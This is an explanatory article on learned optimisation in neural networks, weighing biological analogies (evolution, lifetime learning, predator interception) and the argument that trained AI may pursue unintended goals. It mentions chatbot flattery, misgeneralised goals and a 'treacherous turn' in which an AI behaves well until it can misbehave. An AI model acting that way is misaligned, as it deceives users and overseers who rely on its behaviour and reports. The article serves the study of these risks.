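# Biological analogies for learned optimisation in neural networks

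## What learned optimisation is, and which biological comparisons explain it

Learned optimisation occurs when training produces a neural network that itself searches for good actions by generating several options, scoring them against an objective and choosing among them. A network can also perform well without doing this, by acting on many learned rules of thumb. The two may be hard to tell apart from the outside, and much of the research is about whether such rules, spread across a network, are enough to explain what it does. AI safety researchers usually explain learned optimisation through biology, comparing networks with organisms that evolved, brains that learn, and animals and people deciding what to do.

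### Networks, parameters and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, and a network for sorting pets turns these into a single number, 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses this example and builds networks from their simplest part, the perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) to the sum, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 1 and 1, and a bias of −1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. With a bias of −0.5, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and changing them changes the rule the network applies. A large language model, the kind of network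 behind a chatbot, has hundreds of billions of parameters, according to TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, so nobody could set them by hand.

Training sets the network's parameters, usually by gradient descent. Programmers choose a training objective, which measures how well the network does on a set of examples, and write it as a cost J that falls as performance improves. Hanada compares gradient descent to finding the lowest point of a landscape in complete darkness using a ball. One puts the ball down, lets it roll a little, stops it, and repeats. The ball's position stands for the parameters and its height for the cost. Each step changes a parameter θ to θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, where ∂J/∂θ is the slope (how steeply the cost rises as that parameter increases) and ε is a small number that sets the length of the step.

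The ball may settle in a hollow that is not the lowest on the map. Hanada imagines a set of training photographs in which several Siberian huskies stand in snow, and a hollow that corresponds to the rule "snow, therefore dog". This rule is a heuristic, meaning that it maps a feature of the situation to a response and works in the conditions where the network learned it. It would mislabel a cat in the snow as a dog. Layers of perceptrons can also reproduce any logic circuit, so in principle a network can contain any computer program, including one that searches through plans, but this does not show that training ever produces such a program.

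### Being optimised for something, and optimising for something

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) took up that question in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and supplied most of the vocabulary. They distinguish between what a system is optimised to do (its purpose) and what it optimises for (its goal, if it has one). A bottle cap has a purpose because a designer searched through possible tools for one that would keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal because it does not search through options itself. Similarly, training optimises an image classifier to make fewer errors, but the classifier generally does not optimise anything when it labels a photograph.

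The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, where he credits it to Abram Demski. Filan argued against definitions based on effects alone, which count a system as optimising any quantity that would be much lower if the system were absent. By that standard, a bottle cap optimises for water in the bottle, and Filan's liver optimises for his bank balance, since he would earn nothing without a working liver. He concluded that a definition should refer to what goes on inside the system, but admitted that he did not have one.

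Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through settings of the parameters. A network would also qualify if it predicted the outcomes of several plans and used the predictions to choose one. The authors call the training process the "base optimizer" and a network of this kind a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below", though "learned optimiser" is a plainer name. They apply "mesa-optimizer" to the whole network and warn against picturing a small agent inside it.

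Each of the two optimisers has its own objective. Programmers write the training objective, which the training process uses to select among possible networks. The learned objective is what a learned optimiser uses to select among its own options. It is whatever objective happened to produce good performance during training, not one that anybody wrote down. Once training ends, the network's choices depend directly on the learned objective alone.

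A toy example shows how the objective an agent learns can differ from the one it was trained on. Suppose an agent learns to get through mazes in which every door is red and nothing else is, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A reward for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores. Now put the agent in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. It may still go to the doors, it may fail altogether, or it may reliably go to the red objects. The last outcome would be misgeneralisation, which is competent behaviour in new conditions that serves something other than the training objective.

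The agent's behaviour in the maze does not show that it is an optimiser, though. An agent that planned routes to red things would end up beside them, but so might one that followed rules such as "if there is red on the left, turn left". Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, whether the agent is an optimiser depends on which of these algorithms it runs.

### Evolution, lifetimes and decisions

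The same paper uses natural selection as a real example of two objectives. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes, directly or through relatives. Plants and most other organisms follow heuristics that evolution selected. Humans do this too, but their brains also run goal-directed searches, so they can do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. Humans place little explicit value on the frequency of their genes, so a person who decides not to have children may do well by their own goals while doing very badly on inclusive genetic fitness.

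In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues write that they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny" and present it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". Others often repeat the analogy without this caution. The entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, goes straight from natural selection to the conclusion that humans are mesa-optimisers. Hanada teaches the analogy to students using contraception and the taste for sweet food as illustrations. Contraception is the better illustration of a learned optimiser because it usually takes some planning, whereas a taste for sugar can lead astray an animal that never plans.

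The evolution analogy compares evolution to training and an organism to a trained network. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, describes the version people use to forecast human-level AI. In this version, an outer algorithm searches automatically for an inner one. The outer algorithm does the real design work, while the programmers look at the result and wonder how it operates. Once finished, the inner algorithm runs without the outer one, just as a person can answer a hard question without first raising several generations of descendants.

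Some researchers use the comparison as a guide to method rather than to make forecasts. Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense "except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", adapting the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark about biology and evolution. Stochastic gradient descent is a version of gradient descent that uses a random sample of the examples at each step. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro go further in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* and say that "learning" is the wrong word for how language models acquire their abilities, and that "evolution" is a better one.

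There is some mathematics behind the resemblance. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, models a lineage of asexual organisms whose genotype is a list of continuous numbers, with small variation within the lineage and random mutations from a bell curve. If φ is the lineage's average genotype, F its fitness and σ² its genetic variance, then each generation changes φ to

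φ + σ²·∇log F(φ) + noise.

This is gradient ascent on log-fitness, with the variance as the step size. In this model, φ sets a network's initial parameters and learning rule rather than representing its trained parameters, and one training run corresponds to one lifetime. Evolution is therefore equivalent to a long series of training runs, each starting afresh. Ordinary training is a single run, so it corresponds to an individual's life.

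Byrnes prefers that mapping too. In his version, the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions to those of the trained agent. Evolution's only role is as the counterpart to the engineers. This lifetime comparison is also inexact. Networks often start from random parameters, as *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) points out, whereas natural selection has shaped a brain before it learns anything. People also keep learning as they think. Byrnes observes that a person whose learning stopped would be like an amnesiac, while the language model GPT-3 answers questions with its parameters fixed.

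*Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (Olah, 2021), a rough note by a researcher who studies the internals of networks, compares training to evolution. Evolution slowly produced nervous systems and immune systems that adapt within one lifetime, and training slowly produced networks such as GPT-3 that can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the input, with no change to their parameters. On this reading, human learning resembles in-context learning, whereas on Byrnes's it resembles training. An argument that switches between the two readings is no longer making the same comparison.

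Another comparison ignores how the system originated and compares a single decision by an animal or a person with one run of a trained network. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) recommends roughly this approach for networks used as models of human behaviour, with the trained network tested on the tasks that a human participant would face. Of the three, this comparison bears most directly on whether a network searches or relies on heuristics, since psychologists and neuroscientists ask much the same about rats and people. Olah reports that he used to think the link between networks and neuroscience was superficial, but changed his mind because he and his collaborators kept finding things inside networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. He adds that people who study networks have an advantage because they can read every parameter.

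| In biology | Evolution comparison | Lifetime comparison | Decision comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training process | Engineers who write the code | Left out |
| Learning within a lifetime | In-context learning | Training process | Left out |
| Adult animal or person | Trained network | Trained network | Trained network |
| One decision | One run of the network | One run of the network | One run of the network |

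### What an analogy has to match

How accurate an analogy has to be depends on its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes analogies that help people find and formulate ideas from analogies that support a conclusion, and notes that the support can range from bare plausibility to strict prediction. Writers on learned optimisation use biology to illustrate the concept, to prove that learned optimisation is possible, and to predict what AI systems will do.

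An analogy can illustrate learned optimisation without closely resembling it. For example, a person who uses contraception makes it easy to see how a system can pursue something other than what it was selected for. A reader who grasped the definition through this example would still understand it even if evolution turned out to differ from gradient descent in every detail. The bottle cap example also helps explain the definition, although a bottle cap is not much like a network.

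For humans to serve as a proof of possibility, they must really search among options and really pursue something other than fitness, and a process that selects on results must have produced them. Evolution need not resemble gradient descent in speed or mechanism. It also need not be an optimiser in the strict sense of Hubinger and colleagues, and it isn't one, because nothing in nature stores a fitness function and scores organisms against it. The human case therefore proves only that some selection process, given enough time, produced searchers with goals of their own. It leaves open whether gradient descent can do the same to a network, a question Hubinger and colleagues discuss under the name of reachability. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and a search algorithm may bring no improvement until a good part of it is in place.

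Examples from machine learning are closer. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a network designed to search a tree of possible futures, and experiments in which networks with a form of memory learned optimisation algorithms through training. Vision scientists make similar arguments in the opposite direction, using networks to understand biological vision. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) explains that a network can show how much information about a three-dimensional scene can be extracted from flat images, which is worth knowing even if the brain does it differently.

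Prediction is far more demanding, because the network must also have the features that produced the result in biology. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities gave little reason to expect life. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions. The known similarities should be causally related to the feature being inferred, and the target must not be known to lack the properties and causes that are essential in the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which sets out these conditions, considers the causal one too strict, since a strong correlation is sometimes enough. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, correctly predicted from them that pointed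 rods would attract lightning, and called for an experiment to test this.

Similar performance cannot replace any of this. A submarine moves underwater, as Grimmer remarks, but a biologist would learn nothing about fish by building one. Grimmer is writing about people who treat networks built for engineering as models of the human mind, but inferences from minds to networks have the same problem.

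One forecast about AI rests on an analogy with human evolution. Evolution produced brains that learn much faster than evolution can change them, and human abilities then grew explosively. The forecast is that training will likewise produce something inside a network that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent can add them. Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. If he is right, the history is accurate but doesn't support the forecast.

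The choice of comparison also changes which facts about people count as evidence. Someone who compares training to evolution has to explain why people care so little about spreading their genes, while someone who compares it to a single lifetime has to explain how an adult's values relate to the pleasures and pains that shaped their brain as they grew up.

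## Search, control and heuristics: what counts as optimising

Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a network is an optimiser only if it searches, meaning it generates several candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and chooses among them. For example, someone travelling from London to Edinburgh might compare the train with the plane on price and journey time, then take only one of them.

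Control means steering towards an outcome by continuous correction, without comparing candidate plans. A thermostat set to 20 °C does this by turning the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer.

Heuristics are learned or evolved rules that link a feature of a situation to a response. They can be part of both control and search. A thermostat's rule "cold, therefore heat" is a form of control because heating the room changes the next reading. An image classifier with the rule "snow, therefore dog" does not control anything, because its label does not change the photograph. A chess player may use heuristics to decide which moves to consider in a search.

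Look-ahead means representing future states or moves and using them to choose the current action. A system can look ahead without searching if it predicts a single future and acts on it.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues, Abram Demski argues that people use "optimiser" for two different things. A selection process can try any option, gets a score for each one it tries, and only has to finish with a good one. Gradient descent, for example, can go through millions of bad parameter settings as long as the last one is good. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt. The missile cannot fly one path, see the result and go back to try another, and each turn affects which turns are possible next.

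A controller, in Demski's broad sense, can use search. A chess program is a control process because it cannot take back its moves, but it picks each move by scoring many possibilities. Demski considers using search in this way the best method we know of for building a very powerful controller. Search can also produce controllers that do no searching. For example, natural selection produced plants, which Demski describes as very complex thermostats.

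Demski tried several ways of making the distinction between selection and control precise and found exceptions to all of them. One idea was that selection gets perfect feedback and control does not, but a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still not be searching, and gradient descent often works from noisy estimates. Another was that selection happens in advance and control happens as events unfold, but natural selection fits this description badly. He ended up wondering whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

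A commenter on Demski's post objected to the idea that control is a fallback for when search takes too much computation. If a hot tub is at 60 °F (16 °C) and its owner wants it at 102 °F (39 °C), the best rule is to leave the heater on until the water is warm enough, and an owner who knows this has nothing to search for. Demski replied that search is most useful in chess, where the rules are perfectly known and nothing is hidden. The two points are compatible, because knowing how a system works gives a simple rule for the best action in the case of the hot tub but not in chess.

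### Which systems each definition includes

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of configurations (the basin of attraction) towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition depends on where the system ends up, not on how it gets there. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, even if someone nudges it. A satellite does not qualify, because a push moves it into a new orbit and it stays there. A capped bottle of water does not qualify either, because a water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

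Flint's definition applies to a whole system, such as a thermostat together with its room. Sometimes one part of the system is clearly doing the optimising, as when a robot moves a vase. Flint thinks no such part can be picked out in a tree, which grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling and can sprout a new trunk if cut down at the base. He also asks how easily a tiny change could give a system a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no change that small would make a ball rolling into a valley settle in a different part of it. The robot is easy to redirect because it stores its target in one place, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by an explicitly represented objective.

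"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches through options using an explicit objective. A typical thermostat stores a target temperature but does not search for ways to reach it. A guided missile may also have a simple model of where its target is, but if it steers by a formula instead of comparing routes, it is not an optimiser under this definition.

A bacterium climbing a chemical gradient is harder to classify as search or control. *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs separated by tumbles, which point it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so it gradually moves towards the food. This resembles search in that it looks like trial and error, but the bacterium tests a direction by swimming in it. Demski discusses a similar problem, in which a gambler plays several slot machines to learn which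 pays best. He counts this as control because every play wins or loses real money, even though it also provides information.

The table applies the definitions to these cases, with "control" in Demski's broad sense.

| System | Internal search with an explicit objective | Control | Optimising system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No, though it usually stores a target | Yes | Yes, together with the room |
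| Plant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterium in a food gradient | No | Yes | Yes, while the gradient lasts |
| Guided missile that steers by a formula | No, though it may represent its target | Yes | Yes, together with its target |
| Person planning a trip | Yes | Yes, once they set off | Yes, if they can adapt when something goes wrong |

A system can also search without being an optimising system in Flint's sense. A traveller who carefully compares trains using last year's timetable is searching, but may not reach their destination. So neither definition implies the other. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research wiki about the theory of agents, reports that there is no accepted formal definition, and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it".

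### How a fly can intercept its prey without predicting where it will go

Intercepting moving prey seems to call for prediction, because the predator has to aim at a place the prey has not reached yet. Most modern guided missiles do it with a rule called proportional navigation, which is pure control:

dγ/dt = N · dλ/dt

γ is the pursuer's direction of travel, and λ is the direction of the line of sight from the pursuer to the target, both relative to the fixed surroundings. N is a constant. If N is 3 and the line of sight rotates 10° clockwise, the pursuer turns 30° clockwise.

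The rule works because of a fact that sailors use to spot collisions. If another ship gets closer while staying in the same compass direction, the two ships will collide, because the line of sight between them is shrinking without rotating. If the line rotates, the target is moving across it faster or slower than the pursuer, and the pursuer needs to turn. With N = 1, the pursuer would turn as fast as the line, and the angle between its heading and the target would stay the same. With a larger N, it turns faster than the line, so it aims further and further ahead of the target until the rotation stops.

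Suppose a fly heads straight for a target 30 cm away at 0.7 metres per second, while the target crosses its path at right angles at 0.35 metres per second. At first the line of sight rotates at 0.35 ÷ 0.3 = 1.17 radians per second, or about 67° per second. If the fly turns three times as fast as the line of sight rotates (N = 3), with no reaction delay, it turns at about 200° per second. The turning rate depends on how fast the fly and the target are each moving across the line of sight.

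| Line of sight has rotated | Fly has turned | Target's speed across the line (m/s) | Fly's speed across the line (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0.35 | 0 |
| 5° | 15° | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 10° | 30° | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 14.5° | 43.4° | 0.34 | 0.34 |

As the line approaches 14.5°, the two speeds become equal and the rotation slows to zero. The fly is now aiming about 29° ahead of the target and gaining on it at about 0.52 metres per second, along a line that no longer turns, so they collide. The fly does this without using the target's speed, size or distance, or working out where they would meet.

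*Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller* (Fabian, Sumner and colleagues, 2018) tested whether real flies steer like this. The two species were a 6 mm North American robber fly and a 4 mm Mediterranean killer fly, which both wait on a perch and catch insects in mid-air. The researchers pulled beads past the flies on fishing line and filmed the attacks with two cameras at 1,000 frames per second. They reconstructed 109 robber fly flights and 59 killer fly flights at targets moving in a straight line. They also recorded 17 robber fly flights and 8 killer fly flights at targets that moved erratically. The killer flies' erratic targets were live fruit flies.

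They compared proportional navigation with two other rules. In pure pursuit, the fly turns towards the target's current position. In deviated pursuit, it tries to keep the target at a fixed angle from its heading. Pure pursuit accounted for at most 4% of the variation in how fast the flies turned. Proportional navigation accounted for 23% in robber flies chasing straight-moving targets and 59% in those chasing erratic ones. For killer flies the figures were 65% and 57%. Simulated flies using proportional navigation stayed within about 4 to 8 mm of the real flight paths on average.

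The best fit for the robber fly was an N of about 3 with a delay of 28 milliseconds, and for the killer fly about 1.5 with a delay of 18 milliseconds. An N of 3 takes the least steering effort against a target that doesn't manoeuvre, and missiles use values from 3 to 5. The killer fly's value is probably lower because it attacks from closer range. For straight-moving targets, the killer fly's line of sight rotated at 334° per second on average, compared with 33° for the robber fly. When Fabian and colleagues simulated killer fly attacks with the robber fly's settings, the simulated flies overcorrected and took longer routes.

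These are good fits for such a simple rule, but they do not prove that the flies use it. The analysis covered only successful attacks, and deviated pursuit fitted the killer fly nearly as well when the target was erratic (54% against 57%), though other data counted against it. A slightly more complicated rule, which other researchers have proposed for humans, produces similar paths and was also hard to rule out. Proportional navigation was chosen mainly because it was simpler.

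In a later experiment, Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding obstacles while intercepting a moving target*, put a black bar near the robber fly's route. They added a second rule to their proportional navigation model. The faster an obstacle expands in the fly's view, the faster this rule turns the fly away from it, and the model adds this turn to the one from proportional navigation. In the 14 flights that reached the target when the bar was close by, the simulated fly stayed close to the real one for 79% of the flight time on average, compared with 39% using proportional navigation alone. This is a very small example of distributed heuristics, since the route comes from two rules, without the mapping and path planning that many robots would use.

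The bar also hid the target in some trials. Flies that lost sight of it for 60 to 72 milliseconds sometimes kept chasing and caught it, but they gave up after longer interruptions. When the target reappeared, they turned back towards it more sharply than the two rules predicted, so the model is incomplete.

### When a predator does seem to predict

A weakness of proportional navigation is that the pursuer always reacts to slightly old information. This hardly matters if the target moves smoothly, but if the target suddenly changes direction, a low N makes the pursuer respond too slowly and a high N makes it swing too far.

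*Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* (Martin, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) used this weakness to test rainbow trout. The researchers projected a moving dot above the fish, which tried to eat it, and made the dot turn by 26 to 45 degrees when it was a few centimetres away. The trout took about 42 milliseconds to react, but still got within 1.5 cm of the dot in about 92% of 112 trials, close enough that they would usually have caught real prey. Simulated fish using proportional navigation did significantly worse whatever the value of N.

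A model that forecasts the dot's position did much better. It extends the dot's last known motion in a straight line, estimates how far the fish has moved since then, and turns the fish towards where the dot should be now. The simulated fish missed by about as much as the real ones. In further simulations, forecasting much beyond the 42-millisecond delay made performance worse. So the forecast mostly estimates where the prey is now, and it looks ahead only relative to what the fish has already seen. It involves no search, because the fish considers only one future and no alternative plans.

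The evidence for prediction in dragonflies is more direct. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* (Bomphrey, Nakata and colleagues, 2016) describes how a hunting dragonfly turns its head to keep its prey in the sharpest part of its vision, with a lag of only about 4 milliseconds, which is too short for a simple reaction. The head movements cancel out both the dragonfly's own turns and the prey's motion, which suggests that it has internal models of both. The paper reports that the flight paths fit proportional navigation about as well as they fit many other strategies, so the paths alone would not show that the dragonfly is predicting.

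Blowflies get similar results in another way. In *Two pursuit strategies for a single sensorimotor control task in blowfly* (Varennes, Krapp and Viollet, 2020), males chasing a dummy target followed it in the horizontal plane but intercepted it in the vertical plane. They seemed to intercept it by keeping it at a constant angle of 23° in the vertical plane. Proportional navigation could produce interception that looks like this, but it contributed almost nothing to the model that fitted the flights.

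Artificial networks trained to chase a target can also learn different methods. In *Predictive pursuit emerges in high-dimensional recurrent neural networks*, Redman, Dinc and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next. Networks trained to be close to the target at the end of each trial learned to head for where it was going, while those trained to stay close on average throughout the trial mostly just followed it.

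The researchers then limited the rank of the networks' internal connections, roughly the number of independent patterns those connections can carry. Low-rank networks still caught the target with high accuracy by reacting to it, but only higher-rank networks anticipated it. A probe, a small model trained to read information from a network's internal state, could find the distance to the target in all the networks, but it read the target's position in the arena much more accurately from the higher-rank ones. It would have been easy to miss the difference by looking only at success rates. Even the networks that anticipated the target gave no sign of comparing several plans, so this is evidence of look-ahead but not of search.

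### A grandmaster with one second to move

A chess grandmaster with plenty of time will usually consider several moves, imagine the replies and compare the resulting positions. This is search, and psychologists have measured how far ahead people plan in games like this. Heuristics narrow the search by ruling out most of the legal moves before the player considers them. With only one second to move, the grandmaster has hardly any time to compare positions, so the move will come mostly from heuristics built up over years of practice, often by searching carefully through similar positions.

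Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a player who picks the first good move that comes to mind is not optimising at that moment. Past searches do not change this, just as a designer's search for a good bottle cap doesn't make the cap an optimiser. A player who briefly compares two moves is searching a little. Under Flint's definition, this is the same kind of system however much time the player has. A grandmaster playing a beginner will tend to reach a winning position from many starting positions, and will recover if the beginner makes an unexpected move. Extra time only makes the outcome more reliable.

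Some neural networks have to produce an answer in a fixed number of steps, which may leave little room for repeated search. Such a network might work like the grandmaster with one second to move, using heuristics that approximate the results of a search it never carries out. The question of whether a network searches may also not have a single answer, because it might search on some inputs and rely on heuristics for others, just as the same person searches in one game and barely searches in the next.

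### Is "mesa-optimiser" too narrow a term?

Some researchers think the definition of a mesa-optimiser leaves out systems that could be just as dangerous. For example, a small network might learn to play a game by going to the nearest key, because collecting keys usually leads to a reward. It might follow the wall until a key comes into view and then move towards it. This network does not search or store an objective, so it is not a learned optimiser, but it could still misgeneralise by competently collecting keys in a new level where they are useless.

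Critics add that even humans may not fit the definition. People often consider only a few options before they act, and nobody has found an explicit objective function in the brain. This is a problem for the definition because humans are the standard example of a mesa-optimiser. One reply is that a system can be dangerous even if it searches only some of the time. A prisoner who spends one hour a day planning an escape is a serious security risk, even though the escape plans explain very little of what they do all day.

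Hubinger and colleagues had reasons for keeping the definition narrow. They distinguish the learned objective, which an optimiser uses to choose, from the "behavioural objective", which its behaviour appears to serve. Every system has some behavioural objective. A bottle cap can count as perfectly achieving the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but we learn nothing useful from describing it that way. They expected search to produce more coherent behaviour, meaning behaviour that serves one consistent set of goals, but added in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

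One of the paper's co-authors explained the reasoning in a comment on *Selection vs Control*. Given a very different input, a system that searches will still choose something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The co-author had "fairly low confidence" in this argument and agreed that a purely behavioural distinction would be better, because behaviour is what causes harm, but the co-authors had not found one.

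The research on interception gives this argument only limited support. Proportional navigation works for a huge range of starting positions and target speeds that the pursuer has never met, because the geometry is the same in all of them. It struggles when the target turns sharply just before contact, but trout seem to handle such turns without search, by adding a short forecast. A controller can therefore be competent in new conditions if the rule it follows still holds there. It is an open question how far this extends to tasks much harder than catching prey. The co-author suspected that a missile which had to pick its own targets and avoid countermeasures would need some search.

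Demski thought that learned controllers, which he called "mesa-controllers", deserved attention. A mesa-controller could have a model of the world and an explicit objective, like a guided missile, and still act by formula. He suggested that it might cause serious harm, though not through an explicitly planned "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it can get away with misbehaving. Precautions against learned optimisers might also fail to stop it. If developers prevented search by limiting a network's computation, a controller that needed very little could still operate.

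The choice of definition also affects how researchers check a network for danger. If the network stores an explicit objective, they may be able to find it in the parameters and see whether it is the one they wanted. This would not work on the network that goes to the nearest key, because it has no stored objective. They would have to discover the problem by working out the network's rules, or by testing it in a level where keys are no longer worth collecting.

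## Evolution compared with training: do human goals predict AI goals?

A common argument for expecting AI systems to develop unintended goals starts from human evolution. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans came to want other things, such as sweet food and sex, and pursue them even when this does nothing for their fitness.
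3. Training resembles natural selection in the way that matters.
4. Therefore, trained AI systems will probably want things other than their training objective.

Inclusive genetic fitness has two parts. Direct fitness counts an organism's own offspring. Indirect fitness counts the extra offspring that relatives have because of its help, since relatives share many of its genes. For example, if a woman with no children helps her sister raise two extra children, she adds to her own inclusive fitness. Each of those nieces or nephews counts half as much as a child of her own.

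Small differences in fitness add up quickly. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala imagines a peppered moth that has 300 offspring, of which 1% survive to breed, so its fitness is 3. A gene that raised the survival rate to 1.33% would give a fitness of 4. If the two types started out equally common, the fitter type would make up almost 90% of the population after seven generations.

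### Why squirrels hoard nuts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, made this argument central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online resources, they explain why selection would produce the "wrong" goals. A squirrel could in principle hoard nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring, but it would need a brain that understood winter, food, mating and the links between them. The ancestors of squirrels had to get through the winter long before any of them had such a brain. Selection could much more easily produce an urge to hide nuts, which was enough to get them through the winter.

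Yudkowsky and Soares think the human taste for sugar has the same explanation. Genes could easily connect a sweet taste to an existing reward system, whereas connecting that system to the concept of nutrition would have been very hard. A sweet tooth led people to nutritious food while sugar was scarce, but stopped doing so once people could manufacture sweets.

They expect gradient descent to take similar shortcuts, because it strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. The training data may also fail to separate two goals. If users reward a chatbot for answers they like, "help the user" and "get the user's approval" may earn almost the same score. Yudkowsky and Soares see flattery by chatbots as a sign that training has already produced something like the squirrel's urge. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that small deviations of this kind in a weak system could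 become very large in a more capable one.

In an earlier post, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares separates two claims that people often conflate. One is that humans do not optimise for inclusive genetic fitness. He asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that would do more for their fitness. Most people would refuse. They would also refuse to die and have their atoms rearranged into something that spread their genes as widely as possible, although a true fitness maximiser would eagerly accept.

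The other claim is that the future would go badly if AI systems cared about human values only in the way humans care about fitness. Soares calls this more controversial. It needs separate support, because a person can accept everything he says about scenery and still think AI training will turn out differently.

The argument's conclusion also varies in strength. The weakest version is that a trained system might want something other than its training objective. The book makes the much stronger claim that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict" and almost certain to conflict with ours, however developers train it.

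### Did selection have a target?

Sotala objects to the first premise because he thinks "evolution optimised humans for fitness" is a misleading shorthand. He explains why with an example of deliberate breeding. Suppose a breeder has 100 moths and likes light ones. A single gene, with a light version and a dark version, affects their colour.

| Moth's two copies of the gene | Moths | Moths the breeder allows to breed |
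|---|---|---|
| Light, light | 36 | 36 |
| Light, dark | 48 | 36 |
| Dark, dark | 16 | 8 |

If each breeding moth contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The light version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness figures measure how strong that selection was, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness.

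The same calculation applies when birds do the selecting, except that the traits favoured in nature keep changing. Dark peppered moths spread in England when factory soot blackened the cities, and light ones came back when the air got cleaner. Selection can also lower average fitness. If some bushes evolve trunks, they shade their neighbours and spread, but once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and have less energy left for fruit. Sotala concludes that we should expect evolved minds to pursue the particular things that selection favoured, such as caring for children, and that people mostly do. Developers can keep the training objective constant, so he thinks an AI should be more likely than a human to keep doing what it was selected to do.

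*There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* adds that selection can be cyclical. In side-blotched lizards, for instance, throat colours repeatedly become common and then rare, so the population isn't approaching a fixed point. The post also objects that nature stores no measure of fitness.

Byrnes replied that any two things differ in countless ways, and a difference matters only if it undermines the point of the comparison. A process can also optimise something without storing it. Repeatedly replacing a number y with y × (1.5 − x·y²/2) brings it closer to 1/√x. With x = 4, a first guess of 0.4 becomes 0.472, then 0.498, on its way to 0.5. Each step reduces the error without calculating it. The target can change too. The program AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so its opponent changed throughout training, yet nobody would deny that its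 training was optimisation. The post's author said that this reply had substantially lowered their confidence.

Byrnes is right that cycles and missing representations barely weaken the argument. Sotala's objection is more serious, because the gap between what selection favoured and what people want depends partly on how we describe selection. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, illustrates this with dairy farming. It is more natural to say that a farmer breeds cows for milk, and gets milk, than to say that the farmer breeds them for fitness and gets cows with no interest in fitness. Both descriptions are possible, because the cows the farmer picks for their milk also have the most calves. If we describe human evolution as we describe breeding for milk, as selection for specific things such as mating, gathering food, making allies and avoiding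 disease, people look much more like what they were selected to be.

Biologists still have good reasons to talk about fitness. *Biomimetic alignment* notes that since William Hamilton's analysis of inclusive fitness in 1964, they have learned a lot about animal behaviour by treating DNA as if it wanted things. Fitness is a good summary of what selection favours across many environments, but it isn't a target in the sense that a training objective is.

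### Do people really want other things?

Hardly anyone tries to have as many children as possible. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people compete much harder for promotions than for the chance to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. Births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023.

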